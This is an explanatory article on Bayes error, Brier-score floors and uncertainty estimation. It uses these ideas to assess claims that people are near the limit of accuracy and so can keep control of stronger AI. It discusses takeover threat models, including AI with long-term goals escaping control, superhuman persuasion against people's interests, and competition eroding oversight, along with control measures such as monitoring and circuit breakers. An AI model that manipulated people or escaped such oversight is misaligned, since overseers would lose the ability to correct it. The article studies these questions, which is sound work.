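# Irreducible error and human oversight of stronger AI

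## What is irreducible error?

Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor, given a stated set of information. Even a perfect forecaster who knows only today's pressure, temperature and wind will sometimes be wrong about tomorrow's rain, because the same readings are sometimes followed by rain and sometimes not. The notion comes from statistics, where it is the limit on how far a better method can reduce error. It matters for artificial intelligence because the limit is the same for any human or machine judge working from the same information.

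### The lowest possible error rate

In classification, where a judge assigns each case to a class, statisticians call this limit the Bayes error. It is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the greatest lower bound of the error rate over all measurable functions of the input, which in practice means every rule one could write down, even if nobody could find or run it.

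With two classes there is a simple formula. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, given the input. A judge who must answer yes or no does best by naming the likelier class, and then errs with the probability of the other one, which is min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. The average over all cases is the floor:

Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

A case with p = 0.5 adds the most to the Bayes error, and a case with p = 0 or p = 1 adds nothing. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, therefore interpret the Bayes error as the average uncertainty of the labels. The formula does not include a classifier, so the Bayes error is a property of the task and its inputs. A person can know its value without knowing which rule achieves it. The Bayes error needs its own estimators because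 p cannot be observed directly.

Irreducible error varies greatly between tasks. Ishida and colleagues expect it to be low for natural images and cite a network that misclassified 0.21% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. (A classifier's true error rate on new cases is an upper bound on the irreducible error.) They expect it to be higher for medical images because even medical technologists can disagree about the right label, though such disagreement may also have causes other than irreducible error.

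Many judgments are given as probabilities instead of a yes or no, and the usual measure for these is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and one who says 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, p. The score is then (1 − p)² if the event happens, which has probability p, and p² if it does not, which has probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is above zero unless p is 0 or 1. The average of p(1 − p) over all cases is the Brier floor. Some papers use a version that doubles these numbers for yes/no questions. *Calibration in Context* (2026), for instance, adds up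 the squared differences for every class, as Brier's 1950 paper did.

The two floors are different numbers for the same task, and neither is more correct. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives the measure of uncertainty from a decision and its losses, so two people facing different decisions may rightly use different measures.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic sees two equally common kinds of patient. The first kind has a 90% chance of having a disease and the second a 60% chance, and the clinic has no further information. The best rule is to answer "ill" every time. This is wrong for 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so the lowest possible error rate is 25%.

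Now the clinic buys a blood test. The test makes no difference for the first kind of patient, but it splits the second kind into two equal groups, whose probabilities of being sick are 0.95 and 0.25. These must average 0.6 because the patients are the same as before. The best answer for the 0.25 group changes to "healthy", and the error floor drops to 12.5%.

| Information | Patients | Share | p | Best answer | Lowest error rate | Brier floor |
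|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test | First kind | 50% | 0.90 | Ill | 10% | 0.090 |
| | Second kind | 50% | 0.60 | Ill | 40% | 0.240 |
| | All | 100% | | | 25% | 0.165 |
| With the test | First kind | 50% | 0.90 | Ill | 10% | 0.090 |
| | Second kind, high result | 25% | 0.95 | Ill | 5% | 0.048 |
| | Second kind, low result | 25% | 0.25 | Healthy | 25% | 0.188 |
| | All | 100% | | | 12.5% | 0.104 |

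The "irreducible" error has halved, although the patients and the disease have not changed. A doctor whose error was already at the old minimum could not have achieved this reduction by thinking harder.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows exactly how much new information lowers the irreducible error under the Brier score. The reduction equals the average squared difference between the finer probabilities and the coarser one they replace. Here the probabilities differ by 0.35 in half of the cases and not at all in the rest, so the irreducible error falls by 0.061, from 0.165 to 0.104.

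The Bayes error is less sensitive, because it falls only if the new information changes the best answer for some patients. Suppose a different test splits the first kind of patient into two groups, five sixths with p = 0.98 and one sixth with p = 0.5. "Ill" is still a best answer for both groups, so the error rate for these patients stays at 10%, while their Brier floor falls from 0.09 to about 0.06. The test still helps the clinic, which can now identify the patients with p = 0.5, whose diagnosis is less certain than it seemed before the test. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that extra features lower this kind of uncertainty on average but can raise it for particular subgroups.

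### Irreducible relative to what?

"Irreducible" always means "irreducible given these inputs". Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe three increasingly informative levels, each with its own minimum error: the single score a model outputs, the features used to produce it, and the underlying state of the world. Error that remains at the level of the features can be reduced only with richer features or better data.

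Irreducible error depends on all the information in the input, including any that a judge fails to notice. If a scan holds a faint trace of a tumour that no radiologist can make out, the misses are avoidable error, because the information is there. They are irreducible only if the scan holds no trace. Shrinking an image can remove information and so make avoidable error irreducible. Ushio and colleagues describe an example in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Its labels are in effect labels of the full-size originals, but the people who labelled the same pictures for a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, saw only the versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Their task was harder and left more uncertainty about the right answer.

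The technical literature distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The terms come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge, as TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* explains. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because no ordinary source of information would. The Bayes error measures the aleatoric part.

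The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on risk and reliability in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make much the same point with an example of two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They conclude that neither notion is absolute. In a National Academies Press volume that discusses earthquake risk, a panel agreed with an earlier committee that the label depends on the model of seismicity. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events spread evenly over it, or can model a set of faults whose number, location and state of stress are unknown.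 In the second model, much of the uncertainty that the first treats as chance is instead ignorance about the faults.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) find in *Position* that researchers use "aleatoric" in incompatible senses. Some mean the error that remains with the best model in a chosen class, so the misfit from fitting straight lines to curved data counts as irreducible. Others mean only the error that no model could remove, because the inputs lack the necessary features. The Bayes error is irreducible in this stricter sense. The looser sense would be of little use for comparing people with machines, since a stronger AI system need not be limited to the class of models that a weaker one, or a person, relies on.

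A model's error can also level off and look irreducible when the problem is the training data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example with two types of input. Each label of the first type is an independent toss of a fair coin, while a single hidden toss, made in advance, fixes the labels of all inputs of the second type. A learner trained only on the first type stays at even odds about the second, however many examples it gets, but one example of the second type would reveal the labels of all the rest. This uncertainty doesn't fit the usual division, because it is neither chance nor reducible with more of the same data. Young concludes that uncertainty can be called reducible only with respect to the kinds of data one can collect. When a model's error levels off, training on more examples and training on different kinds of examples are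 therefore separate tests of whether the error can be reduced.

### Outcome noise, judge noise and bias

Real judges make more error than the irreducible minimum, and their total error combines outcome noise, judge noise and systematic bias. Outcome noise is variation in what happens that the available information does not determine. For example, two patients can have identical records when one is ill and the other is healthy. Judge noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, either between judges or by one judge over time. Systematic bias is a shared tendency to err in one direction, such as a whole department's habit of overrating a risk.

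*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made judge noise widely known. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak about an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases. Executives expected the prices to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) describes the three kinds of variation that the book distinguishes. Some judges are harsher than others overall, some react differently to particular cases, and the same judge may decide differently on another occasion. The book uses a separate term, "objective ignorance", for what people cannot know about the future, which is close to outcome noise.

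Kahneman's error equation puts the mean squared error at bias squared plus noise squared. It measures judgments against a true value. Where the target is an uncertain event, the outcome noise comes on top. For cases with probability p, and for judges whose forecasts do not track the outcome beyond what the shared information allows, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (average forecast − p)² + variance of the forecasts

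and the terms are outcome noise, bias and judge noise, in that order. Take the clinic's second kind of patient before the blood test, with p = 0.6. If the doctors' forecasts average 0.7 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, their expected score is 0.24 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.29. Averaging the forecasts of many independent doctors removes nearly all of the 0.04. Correcting the shared lean removes the 0.01. Neither step touches the 0.24, and only that first term sets the floor.

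It follows that disagreement between judges is a poor guide to the floor on its own. People with no Swahili will split over "kichwa" and be wrong about half the time, on a question whose floor is zero. Doctors who all answer "ill" for every patient of the second kind agree perfectly and are wrong 40% of the time. (Where the recorded answer is itself somebody's opinion, judge noise gets into the target as well, and agreement statistics are the usual attempt to deal with that.)

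Bias can also go unnoticed when forecasts are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of a forecaster who faces two equally common kinds of case, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and always says 0.5. The event happens half of the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they never vary. But their Brier score is 0.25, against a floor of 0.09, because the forecaster is far too low on one kind of case and equally far too high on the other. These errors cancel in the overall average. A group of experts who all neglect the same useful clue would look just as consistent and well calibrated.

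### Headroom and human oversight

Headroom is human error minus irreducible error, which is the most a better judge could reduce the error on the same task with the same information. In the last example, the headroom is 0.16 on the Brier scale. For the doctors who score 0.29 where the irreducible error is 0.24, it is 0.05.

The condition about equal information is easy to overlook. Suppose the clinic's doctors, without the blood test, are wrong about 28% of all patients, and their headroom is three percentage points. An AI system that receives the test results could reduce the error rate to 12.5%, which is 15.5 points better than the doctors. But 12.5 of those points come from the test, and the doctors could also gain them if they saw the results. They might not achieve all of that gain, and their headroom would have to be measured again once they had the results.

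Human oversight means people's ability to judge an AI system's work, notice when it is wrong or harmful, and correct or stop it. People might be able to check the system's judgments almost as accurately as any system could if headroom is small. If headroom is large, the system might often be right when its overseers think it is wrong, and they might have no good way to distinguish these cases from its real mistakes.

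## Who argues that people are already near the limit?

Two pairs of computer scientists have argued that people already perform near the limit in tasks that matter for the control of AI. Barak and Edelman make this argument about long-term strategy in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think that many tasks have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Both pairs are responding to the fear that AI systems with goals of their own will become so much more capable than people that nobody can stop them.

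Neither pair writes the argument out as premises, but it comes to this:

1. In many important tasks, the irreducible error is high.
2. Trained people already come close to it.
3. A stronger AI can therefore be only slightly more accurate than people at these tasks.
4. People can therefore keep control of such an AI more easily.

The first two claims are empirical and may hold in one domain but fail in another. If the AI has the same information, the third follows from the second by subtraction, because no judge can gain more than the headroom. The fourth is an inference about oversight that the definition of irreducible error does not guarantee.

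The argument does not strictly need its first premise, that irreducible error is high. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, point out that headroom can be small because a task is so easy that people do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. High irreducible error does make the second premise, that people are near the limit, more plausible, because it narrows the gap between the best possible judge and a crude rule. For example, a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 on the Brier scale, so if the irreducible error is 0.20, anyone who does at least as well as that forecast has headroom of 0.05 or less. But people sometimes do worse than crude rules, so the second premise still needs its own evidence.

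### Chaos and the time horizon

Barak and Edelman base their case for high irreducible error on the time horizon, meaning how far ahead a prediction reaches. In their central figure, error rises with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb, such as expecting the average. The skill needed for a near-optimal forecast also rises while events remain predictable. Once error levels off, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than the rule of thumb, which takes little skill. Extra intelligence would therefore help most at medium horizons and hardly at all at long ones.

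A simple random process gives the same shape. Suppose 80% of any departure from the average temperature carries over to the next day, and the rest of the next day's departure is random. The best forecast shrinks today's departure by a fifth for each day ahead. Its mean squared error is 64% lower than that of always predicting the average one day ahead, 11% lower five days ahead and 1% lower ten days ahead. At ten days, a more capable forecaster with the same temperature readings could do only slightly better than a person who knows only the average.

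Barak and Edelman call their figure a cartoon, and it plots no measurements. They support it with weather records and a remark that macroeconomic forecasting seems to behave similarly. They say they use "chaotic" loosely, for systems in which small initial differences grow large.

Their essay separately argues that if each step of a plan may lead to a dead end, the chance that a system in training ever reaches a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a 5% risk per step, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would get through 100 steps. This is a reason to expect slow progress on long-term planning, but unlike irreducible error, the problem could be overcome with better training methods.

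The limit can be calculated for the idealised pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023). The table has three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between them is at least 5 cm. If two possible paths of the ball are parallel and a tiny distance d apart, they hit a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the distance between the paths grows by a factor of at least 2L/R, or five, by the time they reach the next disk.

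After 12 bounces, an atom-sized uncertainty in the ball's starting position grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit or miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the starting position much more precisely, so the limit applies to any intelligence, however good its simulation.

Long before that limit, even large improvements in measurement add few bounces to a prediction. A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre makes it possible to predict about three bounces, and making the camera a million times more precise adds fewer than nine. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras might predict further than people can. That advantage would come from better information, which people could also use.

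Heninger and Johnson draw a limited conclusion from such examples. They say that many tasks undoubtedly still have ample headroom, and that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as they do when they use climate records for weather too far ahead to simulate. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. They also admit that limits are much harder to prove for messy systems such as the human brain. Knowing that every intelligence has a ceiling is not enough to work out how far below it people are. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that lacking omniscience is different from lacking ample headroom above humans.

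### How close people are to the limit

Barak and Edelman look for evidence about people in Swedish army entrance tests. Using scores that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for men who later entered various elite occupations, they compare the jobs that they think require long-term decisions with other professions.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
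|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, given how much companies pay those executives.

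This is weak evidence for a limit. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, and those who run large firms score about as well as lawyers. The figures also describe who gets a job, not how well a cleverer person would do it. Who gets a job depends on ambition, connections and much else. A comparison among people also cannot show what a system far outside the human range would achieve.

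Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that human limitations matter greatly in only a few real-world tasks, such as chess, which rewards high-speed calculation. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Limits of knowledge differ from irreducible error because new experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

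They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Most existing tests don't meet that condition, because the people in them lose nothing by changing their minds or at most donate a small bonus to charity. Barak and Edelman are similarly sceptical about manipulation, observing that a large advantage in intelligence does not help much in getting a dog to give up a bone.

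Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they do not know how much slack to allow for "well-known but minor human limitations" such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. An AI system might beat the best forecasters only because its probabilities were better calibrated, and it is unclear whether that would count against the prediction. Limited patience may also be more than a minor limitation, if a persuader that never tires can continue until the other person gives in.

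Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had never rewarded people for achieving the best possible Brier score, so there was no reason to think that they had achieved it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied in September that they mean human ability with training and tools, not biological ability. They also think the irreducible error of forecasting can change, because better polling, for instance, makes better forecasts possible. They hypothesize that forecasting needs little heavy computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the accuracy that the data allow.

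The reply fits the definition of irreducible error, but it makes the choice of tools crucial. If a team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can always match that forecaster by copying its answers, and the prediction would be true whatever AI achieved. The prediction could be false only if the tools stay simple, as the original wording suggests. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions by November 2026. Only a clear AI lead, not a tie, would refute the prediction.

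### From a small advantage to easier control

Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control to powerful AI systems with long-term goals only if those systems dominated AI with short-term goals in several key domains. Otherwise, people could use short-term AI to compete with them. They accept for the sake of argument that a powerful AI with long-term goals exists. They call a goal short-term if people can evaluate its product on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. By contrast, nobody can assess a company's strategy for the next decade with confidence until the company has tried it.

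They illustrate the difference with two ways to use AI in running a company. An "AI advisor" simulates the effects of decisions and may recommend one, with a reason that people can understand. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, for example. People make the decision and evaluate the results. An "AI CEO" chooses an entire long-term strategy that has no short justification and pays off only if the company sticks to it. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly, because it resembles a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can explain.

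If the best strategies are inexplicable in this way, a company that insists on reasons for its strategies will lose to one that does not, and competition will erode oversight. Barak and Edelman see little to no evidence that the best strategies are like this, because unpredictable events would upset any plan that depends on a long chain of moves. They cannot rule out an AI CEO with superhuman intuition, but they found no support for one in deep learning's successes up to 2022.

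They say their conclusions are more likely true than false. They think AI will surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They argue that people could defend against hacking by using short-term AI to build far more systems whose security can be proven mathematically. They concede that training on short tasks might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals.

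Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to be "much more tractable" if people with AI assistance can roughly match what AI systems do alone, and more so still if fears of superhuman persuasion prove groundless. Much of their case for control does not depend on this condition. They recommend audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Such measures could contain a system that forecasts better than people, though careless versions could fail even with a system that forecasts worse. Experiments could test whether people catch errors more easily in tasks where AI has little advantage.

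### Replies to the argument

Some critics deny that limits on prediction imply limits on performance. Heninger acknowledges that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter argued that because professionals can keep a ball in play for very long periods, the limit on prediction does not limit the score. Frequent correction can replace long-range prediction. If a device could nudge the ball after every bounce and restore its position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error at the next disk would be about half a millimetre, however long the game lasted. Another commenter added that an AI has to outperform humans, not overcome the physical limits on prediction.

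This is a serious problem for the argument wherever an AI can act and observe the results, as it could in business or politics. It matters less in pure forecasting, where nobody can influence the outcome. Frequent correction also helps human overseers, but only if they can keep up with the system's speed. If they can intervene early, they need to foresee less of what it will do.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* raises a different objection, that the argument from chaos would also rule out progress people have already made. The world was just as chaotic before people learned to plan, yet they have found a great deal of order in it. To show that AI can add little, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the order there is, while leaving room for the progress they still expect to make themselves. The objection is strong against any general appeal to chaos,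 but it has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim only that people are near the limit in particular domains.

Human performance in a domain may plateau far from the irreducible error. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives two examples: protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and theorem proving, where AI has found proofs that people had sought for years. Speed was not the obstacle in either task, which counts against the idea that people are near the limit in most tasks except those that, like chess, reward fast calculation. But in both tasks the available information largely or wholly determines the answer, which may not be true of an election months away. The examples therefore show that people can mistake their own limit for an irreducible one, but not that they have done so in geopolitics.

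The same essay objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. Its example is chess, where teams of a person and a computer beat computers alone for some years, until the person became useless. It also says that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing. For forecasting, its evidence in May 2026 was that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were closing in on superforecasters, people selected for sustained accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The forecasting prediction is about trained humans, so this is not yet evidence against it.

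A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, whereas the essay would have to rule out all of them. The logic is right, because people could be near the limit in most tasks and still far from it in one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow for a few tasks in which AI far surpasses people. But the objection succeeds only if such a task gives AI power over people, which chess, for example, does not.

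Another reader disputed the claim that scientists work towards short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had a plan for proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture long before anyone could tell whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof. A research programme can take decades even when its subject involves no chance, so a long horizon does not by itself imply high irreducible error, although Barak and Edelman's figure combines the two. Superior intelligence could be a large advantage in such long-term plans.

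Forecasting may thus be a poor guide to other tasks even if the prediction about it holds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, called forecasting "a great test case" in July and said he had thought about the argument for a long time without finding a decisive refutation. He wrote that if AI levels off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. Reeves (2026), in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting over the next couple of years, but denies that this would support their wider view. Reeves regards forecasting as an exception and mathematics, programming and chess as more typical, and compares the test to asking whether AI can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

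## How is the lowest possible error estimated?

Researchers estimate the Bayes error from either ordinary labelled data, in which each case has its inputs and one recorded answer, or soft labels, which give a probability for each class. Either way, they have to do this without observing p, the true probability that a case is positive.

The best known classifier gives a crude range for the Bayes error, from zero to that classifier's own error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of cases, it may already be as accurate as the task allows, or it could still improve a great deal. Finding a lower bound above zero is the hard part.

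### Bounds from the nearest neighbour

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the classic method in 1967. It relies on the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar case on record. A doctor following the rule would find the past patient with the closest test results and repeat that patient's diagnosis. The rule is crude, but with enough records its error rate has a known relation to the Bayes error.

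As records accumulate, the nearest neighbour becomes so similar to the new case that both have practically the same p. The rule errs when their labels differ. The new case is positive and its neighbour negative with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same probability, so the error rate for such cases is 2p(1 − p). Let R be the average of this over all cases, and R* the Bayes error. Cover and Hart's inequality is then

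R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The left side holds because no rule can have an error rate below the Bayes error. For the right side, let r be the smaller of p and 1 − p, so that the error rate for a case is 2r(1 − r). This curve bends downwards, so its average over cases is at most its value at the average r. The average r is R*, so the average error rate is at most 2R*(1 − R*).

Suppose that R is 18%. The Bayes error is then between 10% and 18%, where the lower bound comes from 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. It is 10% if the more likely class has a probability of 0.9 in every case. It is 18% if the two classes are equally likely in 36% of cases and the rest are certain. The nearest-neighbour error rate is the same in both situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart. But it determines the Brier floor, which is the average of p(1 − p) and therefore exactly half of R, or 0.09 in both situations.

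Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a probability density and that the density and p vary continuously almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the inequality for all distributions and credited Stone with an earlier, implicit proof. The inequality concerns an average over all the collections of records a researcher might have drawn, but a real researcher has only one. Wagner (1971), in *Convergence of the nearest neighbor rule*, showed under conditions similar to Cover and Hart's that the error rate for a single collection also settles at R as the collection grows.

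In practice, the rule may need an enormous number of records to get close to R. Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh showed in 1990 that, for reasonably smooth distributions, the gap between the rule's actual error rate and R shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/n), where M is the number of records and n the number of features. Halving the gap takes twice as many records with two features and 1,024 times as many with 20.

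If there are too few records, the measured error rate is usually above R, which makes the lower bound calculated from it too high. For example, a measured rate of 25% gives a lower bound of 14.6% on the Bayes error, but if R is really 18%, the Bayes error could be as low as 10%. The upper bound remains valid, because no classifier, including the nearest-neighbour rule, can have an error rate below the Bayes error.

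Other methods that use labelled data have similar difficulties. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares nearest-neighbour estimates with a method that measures how far the two classes' distributions diverge and one that estimates each class's density. It gives minimum sample sizes for different numbers of features. Ushio and colleagues point out that some divergence methods estimate only upper or lower bounds and so have fairly large biases. Another divergence method is meant to estimate the exact value, but its user has to know limits on the densities in advance.

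### Estimates from a model of the data

Theisen and colleagues proposed in 2021 to estimate the Bayes error with a generative model, which learns to imitate how the data arise. The Bayes error is easy to calculate for some artificial distributions. For example, it is 15.9% when two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width with centres two standard deviations apart. Real photographs don't follow such a simple distribution, but a type of generative model called a normalizing flow can transform bell curves into a distribution that resembles theirs.

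A reversible transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged because it neither adds nor removes information. Theisen and colleagues therefore fit a flow, a reversible transformation that turns bell curves into an imitation of the data. They then calculate the Bayes error for the bell curves, which is the same as the imitation's. This result applies to the real data only as far as the imitation is faithful, and a flow that blurs the difference between two classes would make the task look harder than it is. Ushio and colleagues note that the calculation also needs a prohibitive amount of memory when the data have many dimensions.

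### The average of soft labels

Ishida and colleagues do without the inputs altogether. Suppose that someone supplies c, the true probability of the positive class, for each case in a sample. The estimate is then

estimated Bayes error = mean of min(c, 1 − c)

For instance, four patients with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25 contribute 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, and the estimate is the average, 0.2. The estimate applies the formula for the Bayes error to a sample, so it is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the true value. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases is within √(ln(2/δ) / 8n) of the true value, regardless of the number of features. For 10,000 cases, that is 0.7 percentage points with 95% confidence.

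The method needs so little information because it can estimate the best rule's error rate without learning the rule itself. A hospital could use its doctors' stated confidence without storing any patient data, and a doctor could report only the chance of being wrong, such as 10%, without revealing the diagnosis.

A hospital can estimate the Bayes error from records of ill patients alone if it also knows π, the share of all patients who are ill. The Bayes error is then π × (1 − the average of max(0, 2 − 1/c) over the ill patients). In the clinic described earlier, before the blood test, 75% of patients are ill. Of these, 60% have c = 0.9 and 40% have c = 0.6. The average in the formula is 0.667, so the Bayes error is 0.75 × 0.333 = 25%, as before.

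Ishida and colleagues first tested the estimator on artificial data with two to 20 features, for which they knew the true Bayes error. The estimator was fairly accurate even with small samples, whereas a neural network needed far more examples before its error rate came close to the Bayes error. When they put the network's own probabilities into the formula, the estimate tended to be too low in three of the four set-ups, because networks trained on single labels are overconfident. A model's probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for real soft labels.

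To test this on real data, the researchers collected several human labels for each test picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and sorted the ten types of clothing into two groups. The estimated Bayes error was 3.478%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.079 points. A standard image classifier was wrong 3.852% of the time when scored against labels sampled from the same annotators. If the estimate is right, a perfect classifier would remove only about a tenth of those errors.

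### Too few annotators make the estimate too low

Nobody knows the true c for a real picture, so researchers usually ask several people to label it and use the share of positive votes as an estimate. Suppose three people vote independently, each with a 70% chance of voting positive.

| Positive votes | Probability | Share of positive votes | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 1 | 0 |
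| 2 | 0.441 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |

The voters split with a probability of 0.63, so the estimate averages 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.21, while the true value is 0.30. The estimate is too low because the formula treats a unanimous vote as certainty, and treats the less likely class as the likelier one whenever it wins the vote. Adding more cases would not help, since each has the same bias. With three voters, the estimate averages p(1 − p) for any p, so it measures the Brier floor instead of the Bayes error.

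More voters make the estimate more accurate. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate from independent votes is never too high on average, and that with m voters it falls short by at most p(1 − p) / (m|2p − 1|). For p = 0.7 and 50 voters, this bound is about 0.01. The shortfall shrinks more slowly for cases near p = 0.5. When p is exactly 0.5, a case should contribute 0.5, but with 50 voters it contributes 0.444 on average.

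CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels per picture. For that number of labels, Ishida and colleagues originally proved only that the estimate's bias is at most 56 percentage points, which is more than the Bayes error itself can be. Ushio and colleagues reduce the limit to 0.28 points. They assume that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the error rate of a Vision Transformer (a modern image classifier) on the original CIFAR-10 labels. The limit would be looser for the more uncertain CIFAR-10H labels. Even 0.28 points is more than five times the classifier's error rate, so a bias of that size could still matter on such an easy task.

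Ishida and colleagues offer a way to remove the bias completely. If someone identifies the more likely class for each case, the researcher can use the share of votes for the less likely class, even when that class wins the vote. In the three-voter example, the estimate then averages exactly 0.30. But anyone who can always identify the more likely class is already the best possible classifier, and no such person is available for most tasks.

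### Distorted labels can make it too high

The estimate for CIFAR-10 has the opposite problem. Ishida and colleagues divided its ten classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals against artifacts. Each time, the Vision Transformer's error rate was below the estimated Bayes error, although no classifier can beat the true Bayes error. The researchers first suspected that the classifier was fitted too closely to the test pictures. They replaced the test pictures that duplicated training pictures, and then tried a new test set. The classifier's error rate rose, especially on the new set, but remained below the estimate.

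This is because the CIFAR-10H votes came from people who saw only the shrunken pictures. Ishida and colleagues checked this by scoring the Vision Transformer against labels sampled from those votes. With such labels, if 80% of annotators call a picture an animal, even the best answer is wrong 20% of the time. Against these labels, the classifier's error rate was about equal to or slightly above the estimate. The estimate was therefore plausible as the lowest possible error for predicting what an annotator would call a shrunken picture, but too high for predicting the original label.

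Distortion can also lower the estimate. When the true probability is 0.9, a case should contribute 0.1. Overconfident annotators who say 0.98 reduce that to 0.02, while hesitant annotators who say 0.75 raise it to 0.25.

### Calibration and the order of the labels

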